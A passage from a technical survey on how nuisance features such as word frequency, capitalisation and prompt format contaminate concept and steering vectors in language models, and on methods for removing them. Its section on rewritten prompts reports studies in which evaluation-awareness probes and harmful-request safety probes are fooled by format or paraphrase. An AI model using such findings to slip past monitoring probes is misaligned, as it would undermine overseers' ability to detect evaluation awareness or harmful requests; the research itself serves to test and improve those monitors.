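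Two further experiments suggest that the vector works through its effect on the label. On three other benchmarks, with 100 items each, adding a constant to the score of the preferred label gave the same accuracy as the vector. Steering only the final label reproduced the full gain on contradictions, whereas steering only the written reasoning before it produced no gain.

The paper's results for different steering strengths are harder to reconcile with the rest. Accuracy on the original benchmark is listed as 100 percent at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, even without restricting the vector to contradiction items, and as 68 percent at 1.5, the strength used in the main test. But according to the text, no strength restores accuracy on contradictions without reducing it on entailments. If the listed figures are right, the collapse to 40.4 percent is partly due to excessive steering. A label preference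 could still explain the gains at lower strengths if the model was already slightly less inclined to answer "entailment" on the contradictions.

The comparison model, Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct, does not fit the same pattern. Its vector raised accuracy on entailment items from 45.2 to 74.2 percent and cut false contradictions from 270 to 129. Yuan and Vlachos say that this vector points towards the "entailment" label and see the result as further support for their explanation. But every item in the test is an entailment, so either a preference for that label or a real improvement in reasoning could explain the gain. The model was also far below the 95 percent starting accuracy that their protocol requires. The evidence for a label preference therefore comes mainly from the Llama model. Two other results strengthen it. A version of the vector computed with principal component analysis lowered accuracy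 on the same kind of items to 44.2 percent, and accuracy fell to 35.4 percent in a test on more natural sentences.

Cross-Rule Transfer measures behaviour rather than projections. Its equivalent of a control score would be the cosine between the steering vector and the difference between the two labels' output vectors. Yuan and Vlachos recommend reporting this cosine but leave measuring it to future work, so it is unknown how much of the steering vector comes from the label.

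Concept vectors don't always carry a label preference. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can notice a concept that researchers have added to their activations. A vector that only made "yes" more likely would produce false reports of noticing, so the researchers added the same vectors while Claude Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions to which it normally said no. They found no increase in "yes" answers. At high strengths the answers became incoherent, so the control is informative only at moderate strengths.

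*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) reverses the design by changing only the target. Its two vectors are built from the same data with the same method, but the instruction names a different ethical framework for each. If a vector captured its own framework, it should raise that framework's score more than the other vector does. According to the title, the two were interchangeable, so whatever made them work was not specific to either framework.

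### Language directions and capitalisation

Park and colleagues compared all their concepts in a heatmap that contains something close to a control-pair test, although they did not present it as one. A pair such as "always" and "Always" changes capitalisation but not language, so it is a nuisance-only control pair for a language direction. If the capitalisation direction is the mean difference vector of such pairs divided by its length, its inner product with a language direction is the pairs' mean control score divided by that same length.

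French⇒Spanish was the only language direction that did not overlap with capitalisation. This is consistent with contamination, because both languages write months and common nouns in lower case, so capitalisation would change little within that list. The heatmap is not a full test, because the control pairs do not match the capitalisation gaps in the language lists and it has no held-out translation pairs on the same scale from which to calculate R.

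German poses a further difficulty because its nouns are always capitalised. "Freund" cannot correctly be written in lower case, just as a noun cannot gain the feminine suffix "-ess" without changing gender. One could reasonably regard capitalisation as part of the concept for German nouns. It is more clearly a nuisance for English⇒French, where the difference in capitalisation comes from a few types of word, such as the months.

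Marinov and colleagues made the same kind of heatmap for Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using four Germanic and four Romance languages. After whitening, most pairs of language directions with no language in common were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions tended to involve related languages. Directions involving German again overlapped with capitalisation. Because whitening can make directions look perpendicular by default, the researchers rely on the pattern of exceptions instead. That pattern is more convincing than the near-zero values alone, but related languages share spelling and vocabulary, which may enter the word lists as nuisances.

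The 28 contrasts are not fully independent because they come from only eight languages. Of the 378 pairs of contrasts, 168 share a language and so overlap by construction. For example, English⇒French and English⇒German would have a cosine of 0.5 even if the eight languages had perpendicular vectors of equal length. Only the other 210 pairs can be used to test whether languages are separable.

A second experiment comes closer to testing a gender direction for contamination by language. Marinov and colleagues took random passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia and projected their context vectors onto the directions. The two languages overlapped substantially along male⇒female, which suggests that language has little effect on that direction. They separated more clearly along Italian⇒Portuguese, although that direction was built from neither French nor Spanish.

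The passages were not translations of one another, so they could differ in topic as well as language. The results are histograms, with no numerical measure of separation. Marinov and colleagues suggest using texts with the same content in each language. Balancing those texts for grammatical gender as well would make the experiment a proper control-pair test.

### Prompts rewritten with the concept fixed

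The two studies closest to a direct use of nuisance-only pairs both test probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Such probes usually learn to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive format, often with four answer options.

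Devbunova trained a standard probe of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite ordinary user prompts in benchmark format. For comparison, she trained a second probe on data in which evaluation and ordinary prompts each appeared in both formats. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on both formats |
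|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational stand-ins for evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary prompts rewritten in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The last two rows work like control pairs, because the format changes while the purpose is meant to stay the same. Rewriting the prompts in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the standard probe responded to layout rather than formality.

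It is less certain that the purpose stayed fixed. A person who gives a model four answer options may well be testing it, so the rewriting could have moved the prompts towards evaluation. Devbunova's check for leaked answers does not address this problem. The second probe may also have succeeded by learning to recognise one collection of user chats, since all its ordinary prompts came from that collection and none of its evaluation prompts did.

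Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied probes that detect harmful requests. They used GPT-4o to make harmful requests harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless requests. Each harmless request and its paraphrase form a control pair, since they differ in phrasing but not in harmfulness.

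Across three models and two data sets, the probes correctly classified only 21 to 37 percent of the first versions as harmless. After paraphrasing, they classified 83 to 100 percent correctly. Vocabulary also affected the probes, which wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of safe questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". But paraphrasing can change several features, including length and similarity to the harmless prompts used in training, so the experiment does not show which one caused the improvement.

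Percentages like these do not measure how much of a direction consists of a nuisance, because a small shift can move many prompts across a classifier's threshold if they all lie close to it. Comparing the averages of the underlying scores with those for a real change in the target would give something like R. The results also apply less directly to mean differences, because a trained classifier can give extra weight to whichever feature best separates its training data.

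Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, used mean differences. He wrapped identical task texts in six phrasings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use. Pairing each evaluation phrasing with each ordinary-use phrasing gave 36 directions for the same concept. Two directions built from the same phrasings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built from different phrasings had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

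Adding tasks would not average out the phrasing, because it is the same in every pair. A single task recovered nearly the same direction as the full set (cosine 0.9925). Only 27 percent of the variance in the directions was common to all phrasings. The design shows how much a direction can depend on wording that analysts seldom vary, but it is not a fixed-concept test, because every combination changes the target as well as the wording.

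Noël also reanalysed directions that another researcher had published for the same concept. He randomly swapped which prompt in each pair counted as the evaluation, which should remove the concept from the average. The resulting directions still reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores, depending on the model and prompt format. The wording of the test prompts helps explain this, since a classifier could use it alone to tell the two classes apart almost perfectly. Some of the swapped directions may also have kept part of the original signal, as the flipped directions in *SteerCheck* did.

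Vocabulary can also matter less than expected. *From Stories to Features* (2026) builds concept vectors in Qwen3-8B from stories that express a concept and stories that express its opposite. For universalism, the words alone distinguished the two sets almost perfectly. Yet masking the words that best distinguished them left a vector with a cosine of 0.91 to the original, or an angle of about 24 degrees. Masking random words hardly changed the vector. For self-preservation, where vocabulary was much less revealing, the cosine was 0.96. The masked words therefore contributed to both vectors but did not dominate either, though related words left in the stories may have carried some of the same information.

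### An audit of seventeen models

Wider audits can show whether a finding depends on one model or one way of measuring. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) re-examined four kinds of neuroscience-inspired claims about language models, using 17 models from five families with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

| Claim | Main control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Concept vectors can steer a model | Directions for a competing concept and random directions | Survived in models of every size |
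| Steering becomes stronger as models grow | Comparable steering strengths, with settings chosen on held-out concepts | No clear trend remained |
| Neurons represent numbers only by rising or falling steadily | A selection rule that also admits neurons with a preferred number | Many neurons had a preferred number |
| English and Chinese each depend on their own neurons | Resampling and a second way of ranking neurons | Some specialisation remained, but its pattern depended on the method |
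| Models encode a linear map of the world | Held-out cities and shuffled coordinates | Survived in all 17 models |

Several measurement choices together produced the apparent growth in steering. With a fixed raw coefficient, the size of the added vector relative to the model's own activations ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 across the Qwen3 models, without rising steadily. Wu and colleagues corrected for this, chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts, and measured how much a vector for Paris favoured words about Paris over words about Tokyo. The effect then rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95 percent interval from −0.11 to 0.73. This is inconclusive because the interval includes both zero and a moderate increase.

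Comparing Paris with Tokyo guards against one kind of contamination. A vector that only made city names more likely would raise the probability of both names without favoring Paris. But the sentences used to build the Paris vector included the name or clues such as the Eiffel Tower, and the scoring words included "Paris" and "Eiffel". The vector could have made these words more likely without representing much else about the city. Wu and colleagues suggest leaving the name out in future tests.

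Their work on numbers includes a real nuisance-only comparison, although it tests individual neurons instead of directions. They checked whether neurons with a preferred number responded similarly to "17" and "seventeen", the same value in different written forms. In the Llama and Phi models and the smaller Mistral model, the correlation between the two responses was 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. In Qwen3-14B, the correlation for neurons with a preferred number was only 0.01. Written form was a minor nuisance in some models and a serious one in at least one other.

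The language result shows how a choice of method can reverse a conclusion. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's predictions and disabled the most Chinese-selective ones, this harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models. The corresponding effect for English was clear in only five. When they instead ranked neurons by how strongly they responded to each language, they found a clear effect in seven of nine models for both languages, and the two failures for Chinese were Qwen models. This check keeps the concept the same and changes only how neurons are ranked, unlike the nonsense categories used to criticise whitened geometry.

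The world map was the most consistent finding. Linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out cities with an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.43 to 0.68, and close to zero when the coordinates were shuffled. Wu and colleagues attribute this consistency to decoding, which doesn't require choosing a steering strength or selecting neurons. The result could still be contaminated, because a city's coordinates are correlated with its country's language and wealth, and a probe could use either in all 17 models. Pairs of cities at the same latitude but in countries with different languages would test whether the probe uses language.

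## Removing measured nuisances from a direction

When control pairs reveal a nuisance, the analyst can try to remove its contribution to the estimated direction, a step statisticians call partialling out. The analyst can project out nuisance directions, regress the pair differences on measured gaps, remove the main components of neutral text, or use contrastive covariance steering. These methods require different measurements, and some delete part of the concept when it overlaps with the nuisance.

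### Projecting out nuisance directions

Projection requires an estimate of each nuisance's direction, which control pairs can supply.

1. Set some control pairs aside for testing.
2. For each nuisance, average the difference vectors of the remaining control pairs. Put these averages side by side as the columns of a matrix N.
3. Choose the inner product ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv. M is the identity matrix for ordinary dot products and Cov(γ)⁻¹ for the causal inner product.
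4. Compute v′ = v − N(NᵀMN)⁻¹NᵀMv.
5. Scale v′ to length one.

With a single nuisance direction n, the formula reduces to

v′ = v − (⟨n, v⟩ / ⟨n, n⟩) n

The length of n cancels, so the control pairs don't need the same frequency gap as the target pairs, as long as the effect of frequency is linear. In the earlier worked example, the direction was 1.0w + 0.4f + 0.3u, where w is gender, f is frequency and u is an unmeasured nuisance. Projecting out f leaves 1.0w + 0.3u and reduces the angle to the true gender direction from 27 degrees to 17.

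The matrix inverse matters when nuisance directions are correlated. In the earlier case, rarity (f) and word length (l) have a cosine of 0.5 and only length contaminates the gender direction, so v = w + 0.4l. Projecting out rarity alone subtracts 0.2f, although rarity did not contaminate v. The remaining error, 0.4l − 0.2f, has a norm of 0.35, compared with 0.4 before. Projecting out length afterwards leaves w + 0.1l − 0.2f, which still differs from w and is no longer perpendicular to rarity. The formula removes both nuisances at once and recovers w exactly.

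Projection assumes that the columns of N point in the right directions, which is only roughly true of averages over a few noisy pairs. It also assumes that the true concept direction is perpendicular to every column under the chosen inner product. The causal inner product is meant to guarantee this for causally separable concepts, such as gender and frequency, but not for others, such as gender and the suffix "-ess". If gender and frequency are perpendicular under the causal inner product but not under the ordinary one, projecting out frequency with ordinary dot products will also remove part of the gender direction.

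Projection barely changes a direction that has no real overlap with the nuisances. Projecting five random directions out of a vector in LLaMA-2's 4,096-dimensional space removes about 0.1 percent of the vector's squared length on average.

### Regressing pair differences on measured gaps

Regression needs a measurement of how far each nuisance changes within each target pair, but not a separate estimate of the nuisance's direction. The model is

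dᵢ = α + Bxᵢ + εᵢ

Here dᵢ is the difference vector of pair i, and xᵢ lists the pair's gaps, one number per nuisance. Each column of B is the change in the difference vector when one gap grows by one unit. The intercept α is the predicted difference vector of a pair with no gaps, so it serves as the adjusted concept direction. The analyst fits the model by least squares, separately for each coordinate, and obtains α = d̄ − Bx̄.

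Three invented pairs show how this works. The gap is the drop in frequency from the masculine word to the feminine one.

| Pair | Frequency gap | Gender component | Frequency component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The plain average, w + 0.4f, is contaminated by frequency. The frequency component rises by 0.2 for each unit of gap, so its predicted value at a gap of zero is 0.4 − 0.2 × 2 = 0. The gender component stays at 1.0 whatever the gap. The intercept is therefore w, with no frequency component.

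Now suppose every pair has a gap of 2, so every difference vector is w + 0.4f. An intercept of w with a slope of 0.2f fits these pairs perfectly, and so does an intercept of w + 0.4f with a slope of zero. The target pairs give no reason to prefer either fit, however many pairs there are.

Control pairs can supply the missing slope. Two masculine nouns with a gap of 2 have a difference vector of 0.4f, and subtracting it from the target average leaves w. When the gaps vary, the analyst can fit both kinds of pair together:

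dᵢ = αtᵢ + Bxᵢ + εᵢ

where tᵢ is 1 for target pairs and 0 for control pairs. The control pairs have no intercept because two words of the same gender and the same frequency should not differ systematically. This approach relies on frequency having the same effect in "king" and "duke" as in "actor" and "actress".

Regression's main advantage over projection is that it doesn't require the concept and nuisance directions to be perpendicular. It does assume that the nuisance's effect is linear and that no omitted nuisance varies with the gap. Variation in the concept's strength is usually less serious. If pairs with larger gaps also have a somewhat stronger gender difference, the intercept becomes shorter but still points along w. The exception is a concept that grows in exact proportion to the gap. If the three pairs had gender components of 1, 2 and 3, every difference vector would be a multiple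 of w + 0.2f and the intercept would be zero, so regression would remove gender along with frequency.

### How little 11 pairs allow

Park and colleagues' male⇒female list has 11 pairs. A regression uses one degree of freedom for the intercept and one for each nuisance, so adjusting for frequency, suffix, word length and number of other meanings leaves six residual degrees of freedom. Adjusting for ten nuisances leaves none, and the model then fits every pair exactly even if the measured gaps have nothing to do with the vectors. Having 4,096 coordinates in each vector does not help, because the regression fits a separate set of coefficients for each coordinate.

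Statisticians have studied the same regression for randomized experiments. *Regression assisted inference for the average treatment effect in paired experiments* (2016) allows two kinds of covariate: differences within a pair and averages over the pair. For a pair of words, these might be the difference in their log frequencies and their average log frequency. The number of pairs must be greater than the number of covariates plus one. With 11 pairs, an analyst could include both kinds of covariate for four nuisances (8 + 1 = 9), but not for five (10 + 1 = 11).

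Precision is usually a tighter limit than this count. With one nuisance, regression multiplies the variance of the estimated direction by

1 + x̄² / s²

where x̄ is the mean gap and s² is the variance of the gaps. The reason is that the intercept describes a pair with no gap. If all the actual pairs have large gaps, the regression has to extrapolate a long way.

| Mean gap, relative to the standard deviation of the gaps | Variance multiplied by | Number of pairs to which 11 are equivalent |
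|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.2 |

A list with a large, consistent frequency gap is therefore the most contaminated and the hardest to adjust. In the earlier LLaMA-2 example, which probably assumes too much noise, the unadjusted average of 11 pairs has an expected cosine of about 0.31 with the true gender direction. If the mean gap is twice the standard deviation, regression removes the frequency component but adds so much noise that the cosine falls to about 0.14. Subtracting the average of 20 matched control pairs instead gives about 0.25. For a list this short and noisy, either adjustment harms the direction as a whole more than the contamination did.

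When there are many covariates, *Covariate Adjustment in Experiments with Matched Pairs* (2023) recommends a preliminary regression with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero, and shows that the resulting estimate is at least as efficient as a simple difference in means. This guarantee doesn't carry over to word pairs. In a randomized experiment, treatment is assigned at random within each pair, so the covariate gaps average out to about zero and adjustment reduces noise. In a gender list, the feminine word is usually the rarer one, so adjustment corrects a bias but makes the estimate less precise. A penalty that shrinks the frequency coefficient would also leave some of the contamination in place.

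### Matching pairs beforehand

An analyst who can still choose the target pairs can largely avoid this drawback. Only the mean frequency gap has to be zero, so unbalanced pairs can offset one another. For example, "widow" is more common than "widower", which partly offsets "actor" being more common than "actress".

Matching and regression also work well together. If better pairs reduce the mean gap from 2 standard deviations to 0.25, regression on the remaining gap multiplies the variance by 1.06 instead of 5. The paper on covariate adjustment also combines the two methods, taking the pairs as given and adjusting only for covariates that the matching left out.

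A stricter approach is to keep only pairs whose two words are about equally common. This doesn't assume that frequency has a linear effect, and it requires no control pairs. But it shortens the list, and if only four of the 11 pairs qualify, the variance rises by a factor of 2.75. The remaining pairs may also be unrepresentative. If most of them are kinship terms such as "uncle" and "aunt", the direction may capture something about relatives that does not apply to occupations.

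Matching is especially useful for the suffix "-ess", for which no strict control pair exists. The analyst can leave out pairs that add the suffix and use pairs like "king/queen" and "man/woman" instead. If too few pairs remain, the analyst can keep the full list and use regression with the suffix gap as a predictor. The gap is 1 for "actor/actress" and 0 for "king/queen", so the intercept describes pairs in which no suffix changes.

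### Removing the main components of neutral text

Projection onto control pairs and regression both need a list of suspected nuisances. Researchers who study emotions in language models often avoid needing one by treating the main ways that neutral texts differ from one another as nuisances. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the current version of this method in *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had found that properties unrelated to emotion could influence projections onto their uncleaned vectors. Hollowell (2026) describes the procedure and repeats it on Google's Gemma-2-27B in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*.

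1. Have a model write short stories about 171 emotions. Average the activations for each emotion and subtract the average over all the emotions.
2. Record the model's activations on emotionally neutral texts, and find their principal components. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them.
3. Keep the leading components until they explain half of the variance, and make them the columns of a matrix U.
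4. Replace each emotion vector v with v − UUᵀv.

The last step is the projection formula with N = U and the ordinary inner product, but the directions in U come from neutral text instead of control pairs. Control pairs show how a particular nuisance changes the vectors, whereas neutral text shows only what varies most when the concept is absent. The method therefore assumes that these large variations are irrelevant to the concept and include the nuisances that matter. It will not remove a nuisance that varies little in neutral text. The texts must also be neutral with respect to the target concept. Emotionally neutral stories about men and women vary in gender, so using them to clean a gender direction could remove gender itself.

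As a second safeguard, the stories are matched by topic. Hollowell's 205,200 stories cover 100 topics, with 12 stories for every combination of topic and emotion, as in the original design. Each topic therefore appears equally often under every emotion and cannot favor any of them. Neutral-component removal deals with the remaining differences.

In Gemma, cleaning removed 18 percent of the variance of the emotion vectors, which would turn each vector by about 25 degrees if the loss were spread evenly. Removing random directions would not explain a loss this large. Hollowell used 500 neutral dialogues, so if each contributed one average vector, at most about 250 components would account for half of the dialogues' variance. Removing 250 random directions from Gemma's 4,608 dimensions would remove only about 5 percent of the emotion vectors' variance. But differences between texts of any kind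 tend to lie along high-variance directions, so the 18 percent need not consist of nuisances.

Hollowell compared how well raw and cleaned emotion vectors matched human ratings of 45 emotions for valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how energetic it is). The figures are the correlations of these ratings with the vectors' first and second principal components. The embedding layer contains the model's word vectors before any further processing.

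| Layer | Rating | Raw vectors | Cleaned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31 of 46 | Valence | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| Layer 31 of 46 | Arousal | 0.619 | 0.668 |
| Embedding layer | Valence | 0.378 | 0.479 |
| Embedding layer | Arousal | 0.282 | 0.179 |

Cleaning improved three of the four correlations and worsened the other. None of the changes is large compared with the uncertainty. The 95 percent interval for the cleaned valence correlation at layer 31 runs from 0.54 to 0.85, although an interval for the difference between raw and cleaned vectors might be narrower. The arousal correlation may have declined by chance, or because the neutral components contained some information about arousal.

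Agreement with human ratings is also only indirect evidence about contamination. When Hollowell ran the cleaned vectors over 47,274 documents, 90 of the 171 had their strongest response to a number, a punctuation mark, white space or a function word. Of those 90, 36 responded most strongly to the digit in an anonymized name such as "NAME_1". Random directions did this more often (66 percent, versus about 52 percent for the emotion vectors), so the problem is partly a general feature of extreme projections. Without the same figures for the raw vectors, it is unclear whether cleaning helped.

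Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, kept raw and cleaned vectors as separate conditions throughout their study of eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models. They took the components from 12,810 neutral texts. Cleaning made the vectors better at recognizing emotions and brought the valence direction closer to a direction for positive versus negative sentiment. It did not consistently improve classifiers that predicted sentiment from the emotion scores. In a steering test, the cleaned valence direction had a larger effect than the strongest of 50 random directions, while the raw one had a smaller effect. These results favor cleaning on balance, but the layers were chosen using cleaned vectors only, which may have given those vectors an advantage. Khan and colleagues also warn that cleaning may discard information relevant to sentiment.

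A cleaned vector still depends on who wrote the source texts. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, extracted emotion vectors from two models, using stories written by each of them, and took neutral components from only 40 stories. With stories written by Apertus-8B, the peak correlation between the second component and human arousal ratings was 0.17 in one model and 0.21 in the other. With stories written by Gemma-4-E4B, it was 0.45 and 0.41. The Gemma stories may describe arousal more vividly, in which case the gap would reflect the quality of the examples rather than a nuisance.

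Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, found even larger differences between vectors from text and from images. After cleaning, a model's text and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine of only 0.15 to 0.31. But the two vectors had similar effects when Xing and colleagues used them to change how the model interpreted a face, so much of the difference between them may have little effect on that task.

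### Contrastive covariance steering

The planted-topic experiment described earlier tested contrastive covariance steering, which Xenos and colleagues developed to remove unlabeled nuisances. The method needs example texts for several concepts. It keeps only the directions along which the target concept's examples vary more than the other concepts' examples, rather than estimating what to remove.

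1. Average the activations for each concept, then average these means to get a grand mean. The initial vector δ is the target's mean minus the grand mean.
2. For each concept c, compute the scatter matrix S_c, the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over its activations h, where μ is the grand mean. This matrix reflects both how much the concept's examples vary and how far their average lies from the grand mean.
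3. Compute A = S_target − r × (the average S_c of the other concepts). The weight r determines how strongly the method penalizes variation that the other concepts share.
4. Find the k directions in which A is largest (its leading eigenvectors), and put them in the columns of W.
5. Use v = WWᵀδ as the steering vector.

Suppose there are only two directions and the scatter matrices have no cross terms. The target's scatter is 4 along the concept direction and 5 along a topic direction. The averages for the other concepts are 1 and 3. With r = 0, the topic ranks first, by 5 to 4. With r = 1, the concept ranks first, by 3 to 2, so keeping only the top direction removes the topic. But if the other concepts' examples did not vary in topic, the topic would rank first at every value of r. The method can detect a nuisance only if it also appears in the other concepts' texts. For example, if all the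 stories about anger take place in traffic and no other stories do, the method treats traffic as part of anger.

The table compares the unprojected vector δ, the new method, and an oracle in the planted-topic experiment. The oracle used the correct topic labels to project out the planted topic direction. The steering score ranges from 0 to 2.

| Vector | Cosine with the topic | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
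| No projection | 0.849 | 0.306 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 0.071 | 0.543 |
| Oracle | 0, by construction | 0.583 |

The method closed 86 percent of the gap between no projection and the oracle, which projects out a known nuisance direction. Its score was 12 percent lower than its own score on balanced data, while the unprojected vector lost 46 percent. The topic made up 72 percent of the squared length of the unprojected vector, and removing it was enough to restore good steering. The oracle slightly outperformed the unprojected vector from balanced data, which scored 0.565. The natural mix of topics may have already caused some contamination in that vector, but with only ten concepts, the difference may be noise.

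Steering also improved without a planted nuisance. On the same benchmark, projection raised the grand-mean vector's score by 0.17 to 0.19 across three models, and the complete method beat every other steering vector on all four benchmarks. These gains need not come from removing nuisances. Xenos and colleagues chose r and k for each concept by cross-validation, and the chosen r was zero in five of 21 combinations of model and emotion. When r is zero, the other concepts' scatter does not affect which directions are chosen, so any benefit from projection must come from something else, perhaps from discarding noise in directions where the target's examples vary little.

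The choice of comparison concepts also matters. The average score rose as their number grew to 20, then declined at 50. Xenos and colleagues attribute the decline to noise and to correlated concepts. A comparison concept that resembles the target will vary along some of the same directions, and the method then penalizes part of the target itself. Estimating the scatter matrices also requires many examples, so the method is poorly suited to a list of 11 word pairs.

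A related approach removes noise but is less suited to contamination. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break an activation into many features. The method keeps the features that differ most between positive and negative examples, discards the rest and recomputes the concept vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the steering success of mean-difference vectors for survival instinct from 14 percent to between 18 and 22 percent, depending on how many features were kept. For refusal, it lowered success from 34 percent to between 26 and 32 percent. Each test used 50 prompts, so two percentage points are a single answer. The larger problem is that a systematic nuisance also differs between positive and negative examples. If all the positive examples are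 longer, features for length will rank highly, and the filter will keep them.

### When the concept and the nuisance overlap

Projection removes everything along the nuisance direction, including any part that belongs to the concept. Suppose the true gender direction w and the frequency direction f have a cosine of ρ, and the estimated direction is w + 0.4f. Projection removes the estimate's entire component along f, which is ρ + 0.4, although only the 0.4 is contamination.

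| True overlap, ρ | Angle to w before projection | Angle to w after projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22° | 0° |
| 0.2 | 20° | 12° |
| 0.5 | 16° | 30° |

With this amount of contamination, projection makes the direction worse once the overlap exceeds about 0.32. Regression and subtracting matched control pairs would both recover w in every row, apart from noise, because they estimate how much frequency the target pairs contain and remove only that amount. They would also remove the contamination in the earlier case, where projection changes nothing because an overlap of −0.3 and a contamination of 0.3 cancel.

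Whether the loss matters depends on the purpose. A projected direction gives frequency controls an average score of zero, so on average it doesn't score words as more feminine because they are rare, even if the model represents rarity and femininity as related. This is useful for a gender measure that should be unaffected by frequency. It is also useful for steering, because with the causal inner product, adding the vector no longer changes the average log-odds between common and rare words. Regression is better for studying how the model represents gender, because any real overlap with frequency is part of that representation.

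Scoring positive controls before and after projection can show whether it has removed too much. These pairs change gender but not frequency, so their difference vector is close to w, and their score on a unit-length direction measures how close that direction is to w. With no overlap, projection raises their score from 0.93 to 1. With an overlap of 0.5, it lowers the score from 0.96 to 0.87. If the frequency controls' score falls to zero and the positive controls' score also falls, projection has probably removed some of the concept along with the nuisance.

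## What remains after adjustment

Removing a measured nuisance perfectly can still leave a direction contaminated. In the running example, projecting frequency (f) out of 1.0w + 0.4f + 0.3u leaves w + 0.3u, where w is the true gender direction and u is the unmeasured nuisance.

| | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with w | 0.894 | 0.958 |
| Cosine with f | 0.358 | 0 |
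| Cosine with u | 0.268 | 0.287 |

The adjusted direction is closer to w, but u makes up more of it, because removing f shortens the vector and rescaling it to length one enlarges the remaining components. Steering with the adjusted direction at the same strength therefore pushes the model about 7 percent further along u than before. The available control pairs don't reveal this, because the frequency controls now score zero and so do noun-ending controls such as "book" and "booklet", as they would if the direction were clean.

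In practice, removing f is rarely exact either. The estimated frequency direction may be noisy, the control pairs may differ in something besides frequency, and the frequency counts may be inaccurate.

### Noise in the estimated frequency direction

Suppose the average of the control pairs has a cosine of only 0.8 with f. Scaled to length one, it is 0.8f + 0.6e, where e is a unit vector of pure noise, perpendicular to w, f and u. The gender direction's component along this average is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Projection subtracts that component and leaves

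v′ = 1.0w + 0.144f + 0.3u − 0.192e

More than a third of the original frequency contamination remains, and the projection has added an error of 0.192 along e. In general, when the cosine is c, a fraction 1 − c² of the contamination remains.

A retest with the same control pairs would miss both errors, because those pairs' average score is proportional to 0.8 × 0.144 − 0.6 × 0.192 = 0. Held-out control pairs don't share the noise e, so they can reveal what is left. If they match the target pairs' frequency gap, the ratio R falls from 0.128 to 0.050 instead of to zero.

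Subtracting the average control difference instead of projecting it out causes a different error. With matched gaps, the average is 0.4f + 0.3e, so subtraction leaves 1.0w + 0.3u − 0.3e. This removes the frequency component but adds all of the average's noise to the direction. The same control pairs now have a negative average score, which an analyst could mistake for overcorrection.

A cosine of 0.8 is optimistic for a short list of control pairs. Under the earlier, probably pessimistic, assumptions about noise in LLaMA-2, the average of 20 matched control pairs has a cosine of about 0.17 with f, and projecting it out removes only 3 percent of the contamination. Reaching 0.8 would take about 1,100 pairs. With 11 target pairs, detecting the remaining contamination would then take about 600 held-out pairs. Pairs with larger frequency gaps estimate the direction more efficiently, since projection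 doesn't depend on its length. If the gaps were three times as large and the effect were still linear, about 130 pairs would reach 0.8.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports an example of circular retesting from a study of how language models fail on medical questions. Removing three directions from a 4,096-dimensional space cut a classifier's accuracy from 51.4 to 25.8 percent on the same data used to find the directions. Removing random directions had no effect. When the directions were found on one part of the data and tested on another, accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant. The random directions could not reveal the circularity because they had not been fitted to the data.

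Choosing a nuisance direction by the result it produces is a milder form of circularity. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) did this in *Double-Hard Debias*, which aimed to remove gender bias from static word embeddings. They suspected that word frequency distorted the gender direction, so they sampled the sentences containing "boy" twice and retrained GloVe. The length of the boy/girl difference vector changed by 5.8 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for man/woman. They then removed one principal component of the embeddings before projecting out gender, because earlier work had found that the leading components largely encode frequency.

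They chose the component whose removal made male- and female-leaning words hardest to separate by clustering, and they also used clustering to test the method. For the 500 most biased words of each gender, clustering accuracy fell from 62.1 percent with gender projection alone to 55.5 percent, where 50 percent is chance. Tests not used to choose the component gave mixed results. The association of male and female names with career and family words barely changed, from 1.55 to 1.53 on a standard scale, compared with 1.81 in the original embeddings. However, a system that identifies whom a pronoun refers to became much less stereotyped. The gap between its scores on stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences fell from 19.7 to 7.7 points, although projecting gender out of every word had already reduced it to 10.4.

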